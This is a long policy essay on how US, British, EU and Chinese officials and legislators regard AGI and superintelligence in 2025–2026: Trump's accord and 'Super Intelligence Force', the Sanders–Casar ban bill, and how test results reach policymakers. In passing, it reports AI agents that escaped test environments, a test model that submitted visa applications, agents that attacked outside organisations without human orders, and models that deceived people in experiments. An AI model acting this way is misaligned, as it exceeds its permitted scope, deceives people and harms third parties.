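On 29 September 2026, Trump signed an accord with the heads of AI companies. *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026) lists the signatories as Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk. Microsoft and Amazon attended but declined to sign. The Associated Press reported that the accord covered internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. The one-page accord contains no penalties or deadlines, and Trump has called it "morally binding".

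The accord is weak evidence that anyone in the White House had become more worried, since it requires almost nothing of the government. An administration might have signed it to reassure voters even if it thought the risks were imaginary, or because it thought they were severe and this was the most the companies would accept.

On the same day, Trump signed the order to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" across the executive branch. The order applies to official communications "to the maximum extent permitted by law", according to The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026). Stan reports that it also tells agencies not to acknowledge the older term. The new term covers even simple AI tools, such as spam filters.

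The Straits Times describes the order as part of an attempt to repair AI's poor public image. Hindustan Times' *‘Accuracy in language’* reports that Trump floated the new name to calm concerns that AI industry leaders had raised about the risks. Neither reason depends on a new forecast of what AI can do. In October, Trump wrote that the White House considered anyone who still said "Artificial Intelligence" to be "THE ENEMY!" In late November, he announced that the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates public companies, would soon make the new name mandatory. Neither the commission nor the White House immediately gave details, and a binding rule could be challenged on free-speech grounds.

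The Justice Department shows how little the new name can change. In January 2026, the attorney general announced an Artificial Intelligence Task Force. In October, the department created a Super Intelligence Task Force and folded the earlier group's work into it. Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) lists the new group's six tasks, which include coordinating investigations, recommending enforcement priorities and writing guidance on prosecutions. The group's stated targets are foreign states, criminal organisations, and people or companies that use AI for fraud. Prosecutors could have done all of this under the old name, and none of it requires them to believe that AI will ever surpass human intelligence.

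The sudden increase in mentions of superintelligence in federal documents from October 2026 will be very weak evidence of greater interest in the subject. In 2016, the White House used "super-intelligent" for the hypothetical machines that worried people and "narrow AI" for the image-recognition and translation software that existed, so readers could tell which of the two a policy was about. In documents that follow the 2026 order, the wording no longer separates the two, and readers have to infer which is meant from what officials propose to do.

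### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October. He asked it to coordinate federal policy and to report within 120 days on AI's risks and opportunities and on the government's proper role. The force answers to him and Wiles, and Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The other three leaders are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief; and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal government's personnel office. Vice President JD Vance and Bessent are also members, according to *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026).

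The Force has senior members but few powers of its own. Stan reported at its launch that it had no budget or legal authority. But its members can use the powers of their own agencies, and Ferguson was already investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and METR over AI agents that had escaped their test environments.

Clayton explained the purpose mainly in terms of competition. Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026) quotes him as saying, "The risk of not being first is high." He argued that falling behind would increase the risks from America's adversaries, and that leading would help the country deal with them. This argument is compatible with a belief in early AGI but doesn't imply one, since people said much the same about jet aircraft and semiconductors.

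At its first official meeting, on 15 October, the Force adopted its charter, which started the 120-day clock. Its report is therefore due around 12 February 2027. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that the Force also asked the president's science advisers to study AI risk in three areas: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure; biosecurity and other technology with both civilian and military uses; and "model control and accountability". The third area seems to include the fear Trump had called a hoax a month earlier. The members discussed no new laws or rules.

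They did warn companies not to delay reporting incidents. Their first case concerned an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. Michael took on the job of building a system for AI companies to warn the government early about hacks and other failures, and Clayton became co-leader of a working group on the September accord.

Kupor has given the fullest account of how the Force sees its work. According to The News International's *Scott Kupor reveals how the ‘Super Intelligence’ task force will push AI*, the Force mainly aims to develop standards for companies from existing civil and criminal law, and gives less attention to assessing what the most advanced systems can do. That would be a strange priority for people who expected AGI within a few years, unless they were relying on another agency to do the assessing. Lawyers have warned that existing law may be hard to apply,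 since legislators wrote the rules on product liability and hacking without AI models in mind.

In a television interview on 12 October, Kupor said the government would not simply wait for companies to report that they had done their work. The government technology news site MeriTalk reports that he suggested independent auditors who would answer to company boards, with officials able to check the results. He opposed a general slowdown because rivals would carry on, and said there was "no magical kill switch". Officials may give companies more freedom than these remarks suggest. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that Clayton may let the industry set up its own body to write safety and security standards.

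At its meeting on 12 November, the Force discussed cyberattacks carried out with AI. Over the summer, AI agents had attacked outside organisations without human orders. Members considered how to persuade banks, energy companies and emergency services to report such attacks without fear of legal trouble, and Michael described progress on national standards for reporting safety incidents. This account comes from an administration statement reported in CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*. The plan relied on voluntary cooperation, but the 2015 law that protects companies when they share information about cyber threats was due to expire in December. IBTimes UK notes that the administration had not announced any mandatory reporting.

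Until the February report, the Force's public record will probably consist mostly of warnings, interviews and accounts of meetings. Other agencies have committed more. On 30 November, the FBI's director announced a 90-day operation against AI-enabled attacks, as 李 (2026) reports for the Hong Kong outlet HK01 in *AI攻擊提速 FBI啟動90天全美網絡防禦行動*. All 55 FBI field offices will work with the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency to help large companies, small businesses, utilities, banks and local governments defend themselves. The FBI said that some intruders using an AI tool had gone from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in less than three hours.

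An operation in 55 offices takes agents away from other cases, so it is better evidence of what the administration believes than a new name or a one-page accord. It suggests that the administration thinks AI is already dangerous in the hands of criminals and hostile states, and that government should act now within its existing powers. A sensible police force would do the same even if AI never improved again. The administration's enthusiasm for data centres suggests that it believes in AI adoption. Its words and actions don't show whether it expects general-purpose AI to reach expert level soon across most cognitive work, despite the name it has chosen.

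### Britain, the European Union and China

British ministers have addressed AGI more directly than the Trump administration. In December 2025, a member of the House of Lords asked how the government had assessed the risks from superintelligent AI. Baroness Lloyd of Effra, answering for the technology department, said there was "considerable debate and uncertainty" about AGI and superintelligence, but that "the possibility of their development must be taken seriously". She pointed to the AI Security Institute, the government body that studies such risks, including AI that helps people make chemical or biological weapons and autonomous systems that escape human control. The exchange appears in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

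Her answer contains no date, no probability and no promise of a law. Ministers choose such wording because it will be hard to criticise later, so it reveals little about what they privately expect. The institute is better evidence, since the government pays its staff to look for these dangers. Britain's words and actions together support the belief that advanced AI could be dangerous, and they support government action in the form of research. The official position is that nobody knows whether AI capabilities will advance quickly. The Obama White House also recommended research under uncertainty but, unlike Lloyd, added that superintelligence should have little effect on policy.

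The European Commission has been much bolder about dates. In May 2025 its president, Ursula von der Leyen, told a budget conference that when the EU negotiated its current budget, "we thought AI would only approach human reasoning around 2050". The Commission now expected this in 2026. She used the example to argue that the next long-term budget should leave room for surprises, and an early date helped her argument.

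In November 2025, a group of scientists and other scholars asked her to retract the claim. They objected that the Commission had relied on forecasts by the heads of AI companies, who gain from such claims, instead of scientific evidence. Their objection seems fair. Company executives may know things that outsiders do not, but a public body that repeats their forecast should explain why it finds it convincing. The objection does not prove the forecast wrong. The forecast would be hard to prove or disprove, because "approach human reasoning" could describe a system that wins mathematics competitions or one that can run a hospital.

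The EU's actions are better explained by concern about AI's dangers than by von der Leyen's forecast. Under its AI Act, companies that develop the most powerful general-purpose models have had to assess and reduce serious risks since August 2025. The EU adopted that law in 2024, a year before her speech, so it cannot be a response to her forecast. In May 2026, as Stan notes, the EU also ratified the Council of Europe's treaty on AI, human rights and democracy, which would be worth having even if AI had peaked in 2023. The Commission's statements are therefore evidence that it expects AI capabilities to advance quickly, while European law is evidence of the beliefs that AI can be dangerous and that governments should act.

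China's government emphasizes deployment most. In August 2025, its cabinet, the State Council, published its "AI Plus" plan to spread AI through industry, science, public services and daily life. The plan targets more than 70 percent adoption of new smart devices and AI agents by 2027, and more than 90 percent by 2030. Few governments have stated a belief in fast adoption so plainly, although targets show what officials want and may not show what they expect.

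Observers disagree about whether China's leaders expect AGI. In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended an American programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first. That advice makes most sense if China is also racing for AGI. Sceptics reply that Beijing's plans are mostly about using AI in factories, hospitals and schools, and that its leaders talk far more about applications than about machines that match human abilities.

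Part of the dispute is about translation. In April 2023, the Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making body, called for attention to the development of *tongyong rengong zhineng* and to its risks. The phrase can mean either AGI or general-purpose AI, such as the chat assistants that Chinese companies were then rushing to release. Depending on the reading, China's leaders were either taking AGI seriously within months of ChatGPT's launch or responding to a popular kind of product. The deployment targets are consistent with both readings, because a government would want factories to adopt AI whether it expected AGI by 2030 or only better chatbots.

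## What legislators believe

Legislators speak in public far more often than officials do, so there is more evidence of what they think about AI, although they usually speak with voters in mind. In late 2025 or early 2026, an independent researcher used language models to review the public statements of every member of the US Congress and counted only about 20 who took AGI seriously. In September 2026, dozens of members called for urgent action on AI, but by early December they had not agreed on a bill.

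### A count of believers in Congress

The researcher had Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model from Anthropic, search the web for each member's statements on AI and collect quotations. GPT-4o, an older model from OpenAI, then scored each member on how seriously they took AGI, how much they worried about AI as a danger to all of humanity, and how much they focused on competition with China. On the China scale, 0 meant that a member never mentioned China or thought it irrelevant, and 100 meant that competition with China was the only reason for their position. Finally, the researcher plotted the scores against each member's ideology rating from GovTrack, a website that follows Congress. Repeating this would cost about $300.

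Claude found no substantial statement on AI from 151 members, about 28 percent of the 535 seats, and the researcher left them out of the plots. The rest showed no clear partisan split on AGI. The researcher named 21 members who took it seriously: ten Republicans, ten Democrats and Bernie Sanders, an independent who sits with the Democrats. The scores for fear of human extinction looked mostly like noise, except that a majority of the most worried members were Democrats. Members of both parties usually had China in mind when they talked about AI, and the most conservative were more likely to treat it purely as a contest with China.

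The views of the 151 silent members are unknown. A member of the agriculture committee has few occasions to discuss AGI, and one who privately expects it by 2030 may see no electoral benefit in saying so. The researcher counted members who had made striking statements that a search could find, so the number who believe in AGI could be much higher.

The number could also be lower, because the researcher counted generously. The researcher quotes Representative Brett Guthrie comparing winning the "war for AI" with keeping the dollar as the world's reserve currency, and Representative Eric Burlison calling AI one of the century's most consequential technologies. Someone could hold either view and still expect that AI will never match a competent accountant. For Representative Dan Crenshaw, the researcher gives no quotation, only a note that he recorded a podcast in 2023 with Eliezer Yudkowsky,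 a well-known writer on AI's dangers.

The researcher described seven of the 21 legislators as concerned only or mostly with losing a race to China. Those seven do not necessarily doubt AGI. One of them, Senator Pete Ricketts, said it might be the race's finish line. But only about half of the 21 entries quote the legislator on machines that match people, escape control or threaten humanity.

The researcher checked many of the quotations, found few errors, and warned that the scores were noisy. A better test would have two people score a sample of members without seeing GPT-4o's answers. If their scores often differed from the model's or from each other's, the differences between individual members' scores would mean little. The broad finding that few members had talked about AGI would probably still hold, since it depends less on exact scores.

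### Hearings before the alarm

On 17 September 2024, a Senate Judiciary subcommittee heard from people who had worked inside AI companies. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, testified that the leading companies were treating AGI as "an entirely serious goal", and that this was where insiders' views differed most from the public's. The subcommittee's chair, Richard Blumenthal, said AGI was "very far from science fiction". He cited other people's latest prediction of one to three years, but called the date "the 64 billion dollar question". Josh Hawley, the senior Republican, said the witnesses had less reason than company executives to paint a rosy picture. An opinion article in Time, which quotes these exchanges, argues that policymakers in Washington had until then mostly dismissed AGI as marketing hype or a vague metaphor.

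More members spoke about it in June 2025, at a hearing of the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party. Raja Krishnamoorthi said he was working on a bill to make AGI follow human values and the laws that apply to people. Jill Tokuda asked whether a country that lost control of its AI might create an independent actor that the whole world would have to deal with. Dusty Johnson, a Republican, suspected that the testimony had "scared the hell out of many of these committee members" and added that anyone who felt no urgency was not paying attention. Johnson is not among the 21 members on the researcher's list, so the list seems to leave out some members who belong on it, as well as including some who don't.

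These remarks come from *Washington is waking up to AGI*, an article in the newsletter Transformer. It picked out the most striking moments of a hearing that was still largely about beating China. Tokuda's questions also followed from what a witness had just told her, and she may have been exploring the claim without accepting it. Congress was considering a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws at the time, which the article presented as a sign of how little members of Congress understood. A few days later the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop the moratorium, but many senators had reasons unrelated to AGI, such as protecting children or their own states' laws.

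Some members began to write advanced AI into bills. In July 2025, a Senate bill proposed a steering committee on AGI at the Defense Department. Bill Sponsor's *Senate Bill 2604* (2025) lists no action on the bill after its introduction. In September 2025, Hawley proposed that the Energy Department test advanced systems, including any that might match or exceed human cognition across most domains. According to LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), his bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee, and the full Senate has not debated it. Both bills show that their sponsors considered human-level AI plausible enough to prepare for, though neither commits anyone to a date for its arrival.

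By April 2026, members were raising a much wider range of fears. At a House Oversight subcommittee's roundtable that month, one worried that federal workers were giving chatbots sensitive data, and another that an AI system might refuse on moral grounds to let American troops use lethal force. Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, raised AI's demand for energy and its use in the war with Iran. Eli Crane, a Republican and former Navy SEAL, asked the panel whether "we might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction". Robert Atkinson, the founder of a technology think tank, told members he did not think AI would kill them, but he wanted the government to fund safety research.

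Most of these worries were about systems that already existed, so a member could hold them without expecting AGI. The roundtable also gives another reason to doubt Burlison's place on the list. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), from Rep. Dave Min's office, reports that Burlison compared one company's automated factories to Star Trek and later asked what congressional districts should do to attract AI firms. He seemed to believe in fast adoption and to be pleased about it.

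### Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon, who had previously worked at OpenAI, quit Anthropic on 8 September 2026 after four months and gave up his equity. He wrote on X that AI's own developers "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone before the end of the decade. Several current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with him. One, Samuel Marks, wrote that human extinction could happen within a few years.

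*Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reports that dozens of members of Congress called for urgent action within three days. Most were Democrats, but Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, wanted a special session on AI. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, promoted a bill requiring developers to build a "kill switch" into AI systems. Senator Ruben Gallego proposed a bipartisan select committee. Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, demanded a classified briefing for every senator on the testing of advanced models, China's access to chips, and AI-enabled cyberattacks.

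These calls are weaker evidence of belief than some members' earlier statements. In September, reporters were asking everyone in Congress about Coxon, an election was eight weeks away, and members risked nothing by saying that somebody should act. Don Beyer, a Democrat on the researcher's list, had argued well before the resignation that Congress could not ignore even a one-in-a-thousand chance of human extinction.

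Legislators who took AI seriously also did not always call for haste. Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican on the list, had asked at the June 2025 hearing about AI that automates AI research, and had introduced the kill-switch bill with Lieu. After Coxon's warning, he wrote that "we need AI to flourish" and called for "deliberate, thoughtful, and prudent policymaking".

### Members who were not persuaded

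The ranking Democrat on a committee (its most senior member from the minority party) told Solender anonymously that Coxon was wrong, and that people who arrive with "extreme predictions like that" usually undermine their own credibility. The remark is useful because it was a private judgment by someone whose party had good reason to attack Republicans for inaction. It also suggests that other members may have appeared to agree in public while privately sharing this member's doubts.

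Some Republicans questioned the motives of the companies whose leaders wanted to slow down. Troy Downing of Montana saw "a false sense of urgency" and pointed out that any executive who feared AI could stop developing it. Brad Knott of North Carolina suspected big companies of wanting regulation to suppress their competitors. *Republican Lawmakers Question Big Tech's AI Doomsday Warnings* (Prior, 2026) quotes both. A company could exploit a danger whether it was real or invented, so Knott's suspicion has no bearing on how capable AI will become.

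Downing, a former research scientist at New York University's mathematics institute, also does not fit the list-maker's conclusion that those who know the technology fear it. The list-maker based this conclusion on three people, too few to establish a rule. All three were among the members most worried about AI safety and had technical training: Bill Foster is a physicist who used neural networks in the 1990s, Lieu has a computer science degree, and Beyer enrolled in a master's programme in machine learning in his seventies.

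Other Republicans were more skeptical of Congress than of AI. Ralph Norman of South Carolina would not support a law before the end of the year because the subject was "too complex". Jimmy Patronis of Florida expected AI to cure cancer and thought it needed a kill switch, but he considered Congress unqualified to tell the industry how to build one. Congress lacks technical staff, so even someone who expects AGI soon could reasonably share this worry.

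The House Speaker, Mike Johnson, told CNN that if Congress rushed into an emergency session, "we will lose the race to China". eNCA's *Alarm over AI grows as divided US Congress struggles to act* (2026) reports that he preferred a meeting with top AI executives. Johnson's argument depends on AI being powerful, because losing a race for an unimportant technology would do little harm. He may share much of Coxon's view of where AI is heading and still oppose regulation.

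Not all Republicans agreed with him. Jay Obernolte of California, who chaired the House AI task force, said that "the sooner we can act, the better", and feared an AI accident on the scale of Chernobyl. In June he and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, had published a draft bill, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, whose first title covers governing the most advanced AI.

### Why concern seldom becomes law

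Congress might have passed nothing that autumn even if it had been full of worried members. A House bill first goes to every committee with authority over some part of it, and a committee's chair can usually stop it by declining to schedule a vote. An AI bill can go to many committees because AI affects so many subjects. LegiScan's *American Leadership in AI Act* (2026) shows that a broad AI bill introduced by five members in April 2026 went to seven: science, energy and commerce, agriculture, oversight, education, judiciary, and ways and means, which writes tax law. A Speaker who wants the bill to move can set these committees a deadline.

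A select committee could bring work on AI together in one place. Lieu had privately suggested one to Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, who had not decided whether to create it. Some members resented the idea because it might take work from their own committees. The anonymous ranking member who dismissed Coxon supported it because their staff would then not have to spend time learning about AI. Support for a select committee is therefore poor evidence that a member expects AGI.

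When the House returned on 14 September, it also had only four working days left before members went home to campaign. Johnson used some of that time for a narrower bill on data centres. In the Senate, most bills need 60 of the 100 votes to get past a filibuster, in which a minority blocks a bill by refusing to end debate. The president can then veto what passes, and Congress needs a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override the veto.

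Maxwell Frost, a Florida Democrat, said at the April roundtable that he had no faith in Congress to put sensible guardrails in place. Many members may have shared his fears and pessimism, but their records would have been as empty as those of members who thought the subject was science fiction.

### The Sanders and Casar bill

Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) calls Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban on superintelligence. He announced the proposal on 3 September, and on 23 September he and Representative Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, unveiled the bill. It would ban superintelligence permanently and pause the most advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Companies would then have to submit plans before developing an advanced system and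 get approval before releasing it. Some offences would carry up to 20 years in prison.

The sponsors changed their definition of superintelligence before the bill's launch. An early summary, Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covers systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, which would ban AGI too. By the launch, the bill covered AI that exceeds human performance across most domains, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. That wording excludes systems that only match human performance. Both versions also cover any AI able to disempower humanity.

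The bill may cover many more systems than the new definition suggests. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that the bill would also ban systems with "precursor" abilities, such as deceiving people, modifying their own functions or helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. In 2025, Anthropic's researchers found that models from all the major companies would deceive people in some experiments. The clause might therefore apply to products already on sale, depending on how the new department interpreted it.

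Sanders argued that if the industry's leaders acknowledged they were losing control, it was irresponsible to let them build anything more advanced. He did not rely on a forecast of his own, and the argument holds whether superintelligence is three years away or thirty. A member's support for the bill is therefore better evidence of how they see the danger than of when they expect superintelligence. Several AI company employees endorsed the bill. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but wanted a more measured proposal.

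Neither the superintelligence ban nor an earlier bill that Sanders championed has got past committee. The earlier bill would stop data centre construction until Congress passes laws to protect the public from AI. Congress Docket's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) shows it going to the Senate Commerce Committee on 25 March, with no action since. An identical House bill followed on 24 June, and LegiScan's *US HB9442* (2026) shows it going to two committees. The ban went to the Senate Commerce Committee in September and had not moved by 2 December, according to Gioino's *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency* (2026). Unfinished bills lapse when a Congress ends in early January, so Sanders will have to introduce the ban again.

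### After the November elections

Democrats won both chambers on 3 November. The next day, Ansari wrote that their first-day agenda in the new Congress should include a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence. In April she had talked about Iran and energy, so either her beliefs had changed or she had found a cause that her voters and colleagues now cared about. Abdul El-Sayed, the new senator-elect from Michigan, has backed proposals similar to Sanders's and wants an independent technical agency with powers like the Food and Drug Administration's.

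The election is weak evidence of what voters think of AGI. In an NBC News exit poll cited in MeriTalk's *Democrats Eye Stronger AI Oversight in 120th Congress*, 65 percent of Democrats and 39 percent of Republicans called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. These figures don't distinguish voters angry about electricity bills from voters afraid of extinction. Members of Congress who respond to these voters may regulate data centres without regulating superintelligence.

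On 2 December, Sanders declared on the Senate floor that AI is a national emergency, though only the president can make such a declaration with legal effect. In *Bernie Sanders to declare AI a national emergency*, Curi (2026) describes the speech as groundwork for a fight over AI's existential risks before the 2028 presidential election. Sanders is due to chair the Senate's health, education and labour committee, which would let him hold hearings about AI and jobs.

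Sanders's bill, however, is before the Commerce Committee. Maria Cantwell, the Democrat in line to chair it, has published her own framework, which calls for enforceable standards from the government's technical standards agency, independent audits before a model's release and mandatory incident reports. Cantwell may take the risks of AI as seriously as Sanders does without advancing his ban. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* lists other Democratic plans, including federal charters for AI companies, similar to bank charters, and Trahan's draft law to make developers liable for harm their systems cause.

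Democrats will find it much easier to investigate than to legislate. As committee chairs, they can call witnesses and demand documents without the president's consent. Even before taking over, the senior Democrats on the House committees asked five AI companies to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours of detecting them. A law would need Republican votes in the Senate and either Trump's signature or enough support to override his veto. Supporters could also attach AI rules, including text from bills stalled in committee, to a bill that Congress has to pass, such as the annual defence authorisation.

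As of 4 December, members had not settled on the main ideas for a law. The Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that they also disagreed over whether federal rules should override state ones, and had not decided whether to create a new Senate committee for AI. The leading proposals were safety standards, independent evaluation, incident reporting, transparency rules and kill switches. All of these would be useful for the systems that existed in 2026, so a member who thinks AGI is fifty years away could vote for all of them.

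### Britain and the European Parliament

The House of Lords debated superintelligent AI on 29 January 2026, a few weeks after Baroness Lloyd had told peers that the government took the possibility seriously. Lord Tarassenko, an Oxford engineering professor who sits without a party, used a five-level scale from a Google DeepMind paper, on which level 1 AI equals an unskilled person and level 5 AI outperforms everyone. He said that narrow systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, had already reached level 5, but that general AI was still at level 1.

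The paper first appeared in 2023 and rated the chatbots of that time, so it was weak evidence about the models of January 2026. Tarassenko said the next generation of leading models would probably achieve "general AGI", by which he seems to have meant level 2, roughly the ability of a typical skilled adult.

He mostly described other people's disagreement about superintelligence. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on AI, thought it was much closer than many of his colleagues did. A minority, including AI researcher Yann LeCun, thought it was a long way off and that nobody would build it from language models, because language is only a small part of intelligence and the real world is messy.

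Tarassenko's firmest doubt was about a moratorium. After talking to colleagues at the AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national centre for AI research, he had concluded that nobody could enforce one. He wanted a commission on the ethics of superintelligence and a consultation on regulating general AI, including whether to require companies by law to submit their models for testing. Like Moran in Washington, he expected rapid progress and saw real risks, but did not want to stop development. His speech is in Parallel Parliament's *Superintelligent AI Debate*.

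Later in 2026, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill to ban superintelligence in Britain. ControlAI, a campaign group that also briefs legislators, drafted it. According to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*, the bill would cover AI that can seriously damage national security because it can displace or evade the human authorities meant to control it. The bill would also restrict precursors to such AI, create new criminal offences and require the government to seek a worldwide ban.

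Unlike Sanders and Casar's definition, Sobel's does not compare AI with human intelligence. An MP could therefore support his bill without any view on when AI will match people, provided they think the kind of system it defines is possible. Sobel told the Commons that no company, government or individual knew how to keep superintelligent AI under human control. He introduced the proposal as a private member's bill, which MPs outside the government can use to propose laws. Such bills rarely become law, because they get little parliamentary time and usually lack government support. The bill's failure would therefore be weak evidence of what MPs believe, and a government that privately agreed with Sobel might still prefer to write its own law.

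Members of the European Parliament took up the subject earlier. In April 2023, a dozen of those working on the EU's AI Act called for a world summit on "very powerful" AI. They were responding to an open letter that asked AI companies for a six-month pause, but they distanced themselves from its more alarmist claims. Unlike their American counterparts, they already had a bill in progress, so they could add duties for developers of general-purpose models without first agreeing on whether AGI was coming. The final act included those duties.

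## How evidence about AI reaches policymakers and what changes their minds

A minister almost never sees the results of an AI test as the testers recorded them. The company that built the system, an outside evaluator and the minister's own staff usually shorten them first, and each round of shortening takes time. Policymakers also learn about AI by using chatbots, meeting campaigners and reading about accidents, which may change their minds more than any test result does.

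### From the laboratory to a decision

Suppose a company's engineers find that their newest model can break into a typical hospital's computer network without human help. The company decides what to publish, and may wait until it releases the model. It has good reason to withhold details that would help criminals, but it can also leave out how many attempts failed, what each attempt cost, or whether an engineer had to give the model a hint. After AI agents attacked outside organisations in summer 2026, Tkeshelashvili and colleagues noted that the three published reports varied greatly in detail and rigour, and were still asking what instructions the agents had received.

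An outside evaluator can correct some of this, but only if the company cooperates. When METR assessed Anthropic's research in October 2026, for example, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Outside testing may take weeks, and the result will depend on the test conditions. In the hospital example, the evaluator might find that the model succeeds in 40 percent of attempts on a simulated network with no security staff watching.

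Someone on the minister's or legislator's staff then has to fit this onto a page, and the conditions are the easiest part to cut. For example, METR's time horizon of at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview can easily become the false claim that AI can work alone for 16 hours. García Martínez, who briefs British parliamentarians for the campaign group ControlAI, writes in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that they often have only two to five staff to cover every subject.

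The minister or legislator who decides may hear only one sentence about the result, between meetings. They also need to know what they could do about it. García Martínez recalls a parliamentarian who interrupted her to say, "I can go home very aware and still not know what to do." A health minister might accept all the evidence about the hospital networks and still have no bill or budget that could include a response until the autumn.

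If all this takes six months, the minister will be deciding about an old model, and even at METR's slowest growth rate the best systems' time horizon will have nearly doubled. These delays make policymakers underestimate AI. But the same process can make them overestimate it, because companies have more reason to publicise an impressive result than a string of failures.

A warning from someone policymakers already trust can skip most of these steps. The head of MI5, Britain's domestic intelligence agency, said in a public speech that autonomous AI systems might one day evade human control. A member of the House of Lords then cited the warning in a question to the government, and the House of Lords Library wrote a briefing on the subject for other members. The warning, as quoted in the briefing, included no test results.

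### What benchmarks leave out

Some of the evidence would be of limited use to policymakers even if it reached them intact. On 18 September 2025, about 80 people from government, industry and research met in the US Capitol to discuss AGI. The Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, organised the meeting with money from the Future of Life Institute. According to the federation's *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026), participants thought that benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing AI systems, are poorly suited to judging strategic risk.

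One of the participants' examples was the LSAT, the American law-school admission test. A high score shows that a model can answer reasoning questions under exam conditions, but the Justice Department cannot tell from it whether the model could run a fraud investigation for a month, how often it would invent evidence, or what it would cost. The participants wanted officials to watch for broader abilities instead: automating much of research and development, working for long periods without supervision, and making a real contribution to military or strategic decisions.

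This was only the opinion of people at a meeting, but it seems right about exams like the LSAT. The proposed thresholds also have problems. A chatbot that summarises intelligence reports arguably already contributes to strategic decisions. Somebody would also have to test whether a system had crossed a threshold, and if the government couldn't, it would have to ask the company. Benchmarks let anyone repeat the same test on next year's models. An agency could combine the two by deciding in advance which test result would count as crossing a threshold. For example, it could say that AI has automated much of research when a model can reproduce half of a set of recent projects for less than a junior researcher's salary.

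### What national-security officials say about their colleagues

IST asked its respondents to name the most significant gap in the US national-security community's understanding of AI. It reports near-universal agreement that the community underestimates the pace of progress. "We are fighting the war of 2023 still," one respondent wrote. Others described colleagues who were only now starting conversations that specialists held years earlier, or who assumed they had plenty of time to plan.

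Many respondents also said that the government, especially its senior officials, lacked technical expertise. It therefore depended on AI companies to explain what their products could do, and one respondent feared that this would let the companies shape policy for profit. Others said the government had spent too little on testing and could not check an AI system's behaviour before using it for military work.

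Not all respondents thought their colleagues were too sceptical. One said that leaders overestimate what AI can do now and in the near future, and underestimate how hard AI is to fit into military equipment. Another complained that companies promise everything while their models "fail drastically" in national-security settings. These answers are hard to reconcile with near-universal agreement, and IST gives no counts to settle the matter. The open questions were optional, and IST's researchers used language models to help find themes before reading the answers. IST also asked respondents to describe a gap, so anyone who thought their colleagues understood AI well had little to write.

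The complaint about pace is odd because IST's respondents themselves gave a median date of 2032 for human-level AI. If people in national security typically expect it that soon, they are hardly underestimating the pace.

One explanation is that the respondents are unusual. Nearly all of them had worked on AI policy, so they may have been accurately describing less interested colleagues. *DoD & AGI Preparedness* (Beall, 2025) supports this. Beall, who used to work at the Pentagon, said in May 2025 that many people in Washington were unaware that AGI might arrive early, or discounted the possibility. He partly blamed technologists, some of whom had avoided raising the subject with officials because they feared that government interest would speed up the race.

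Alternatively, officials may be misreading each other. Someone who expects AGI by 2032 may keep quiet in meetings for fear of sounding foolish, and take everyone else's silence for doubt. Beall's talk also offers some support for this explanation. He said that many of the legislators and officials he spoke to reacted with resignation and told him that nothing could stop AGI, which suggests they had not dismissed the prospect. In the clearest example, British MPs and their staff told ControlAI that nobody would sign a draft statement that mentioned the risk of extinction, but more than 100 legislators later signed it.

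The unusual sample probably explains more than misreading does, because the evidence for misreading is a few anecdotes. IST could test both explanations by asking respondents what date their colleagues would give, then asking the colleagues.

The contradiction may also be smaller than it seems, because some respondents were complaining about how the government plans. An army, for example, can keep buying equipment based on 2023 assumptions after most of its officers have stopped believing them.

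### Congress and the Office of Technology Assessment

Congress is even shorter on technical advice than the executive branch. Transformer's *How to fill Congress’s AI knowledge gap* reports that briefings by companies fill the gap. In the article, Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, says congressional staff come to him with little more instruction than that their boss "wants to do something on AI". Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute, another think tank, points out that civil servants in parliamentary systems do more to develop policy, while Congress has to write laws itself.

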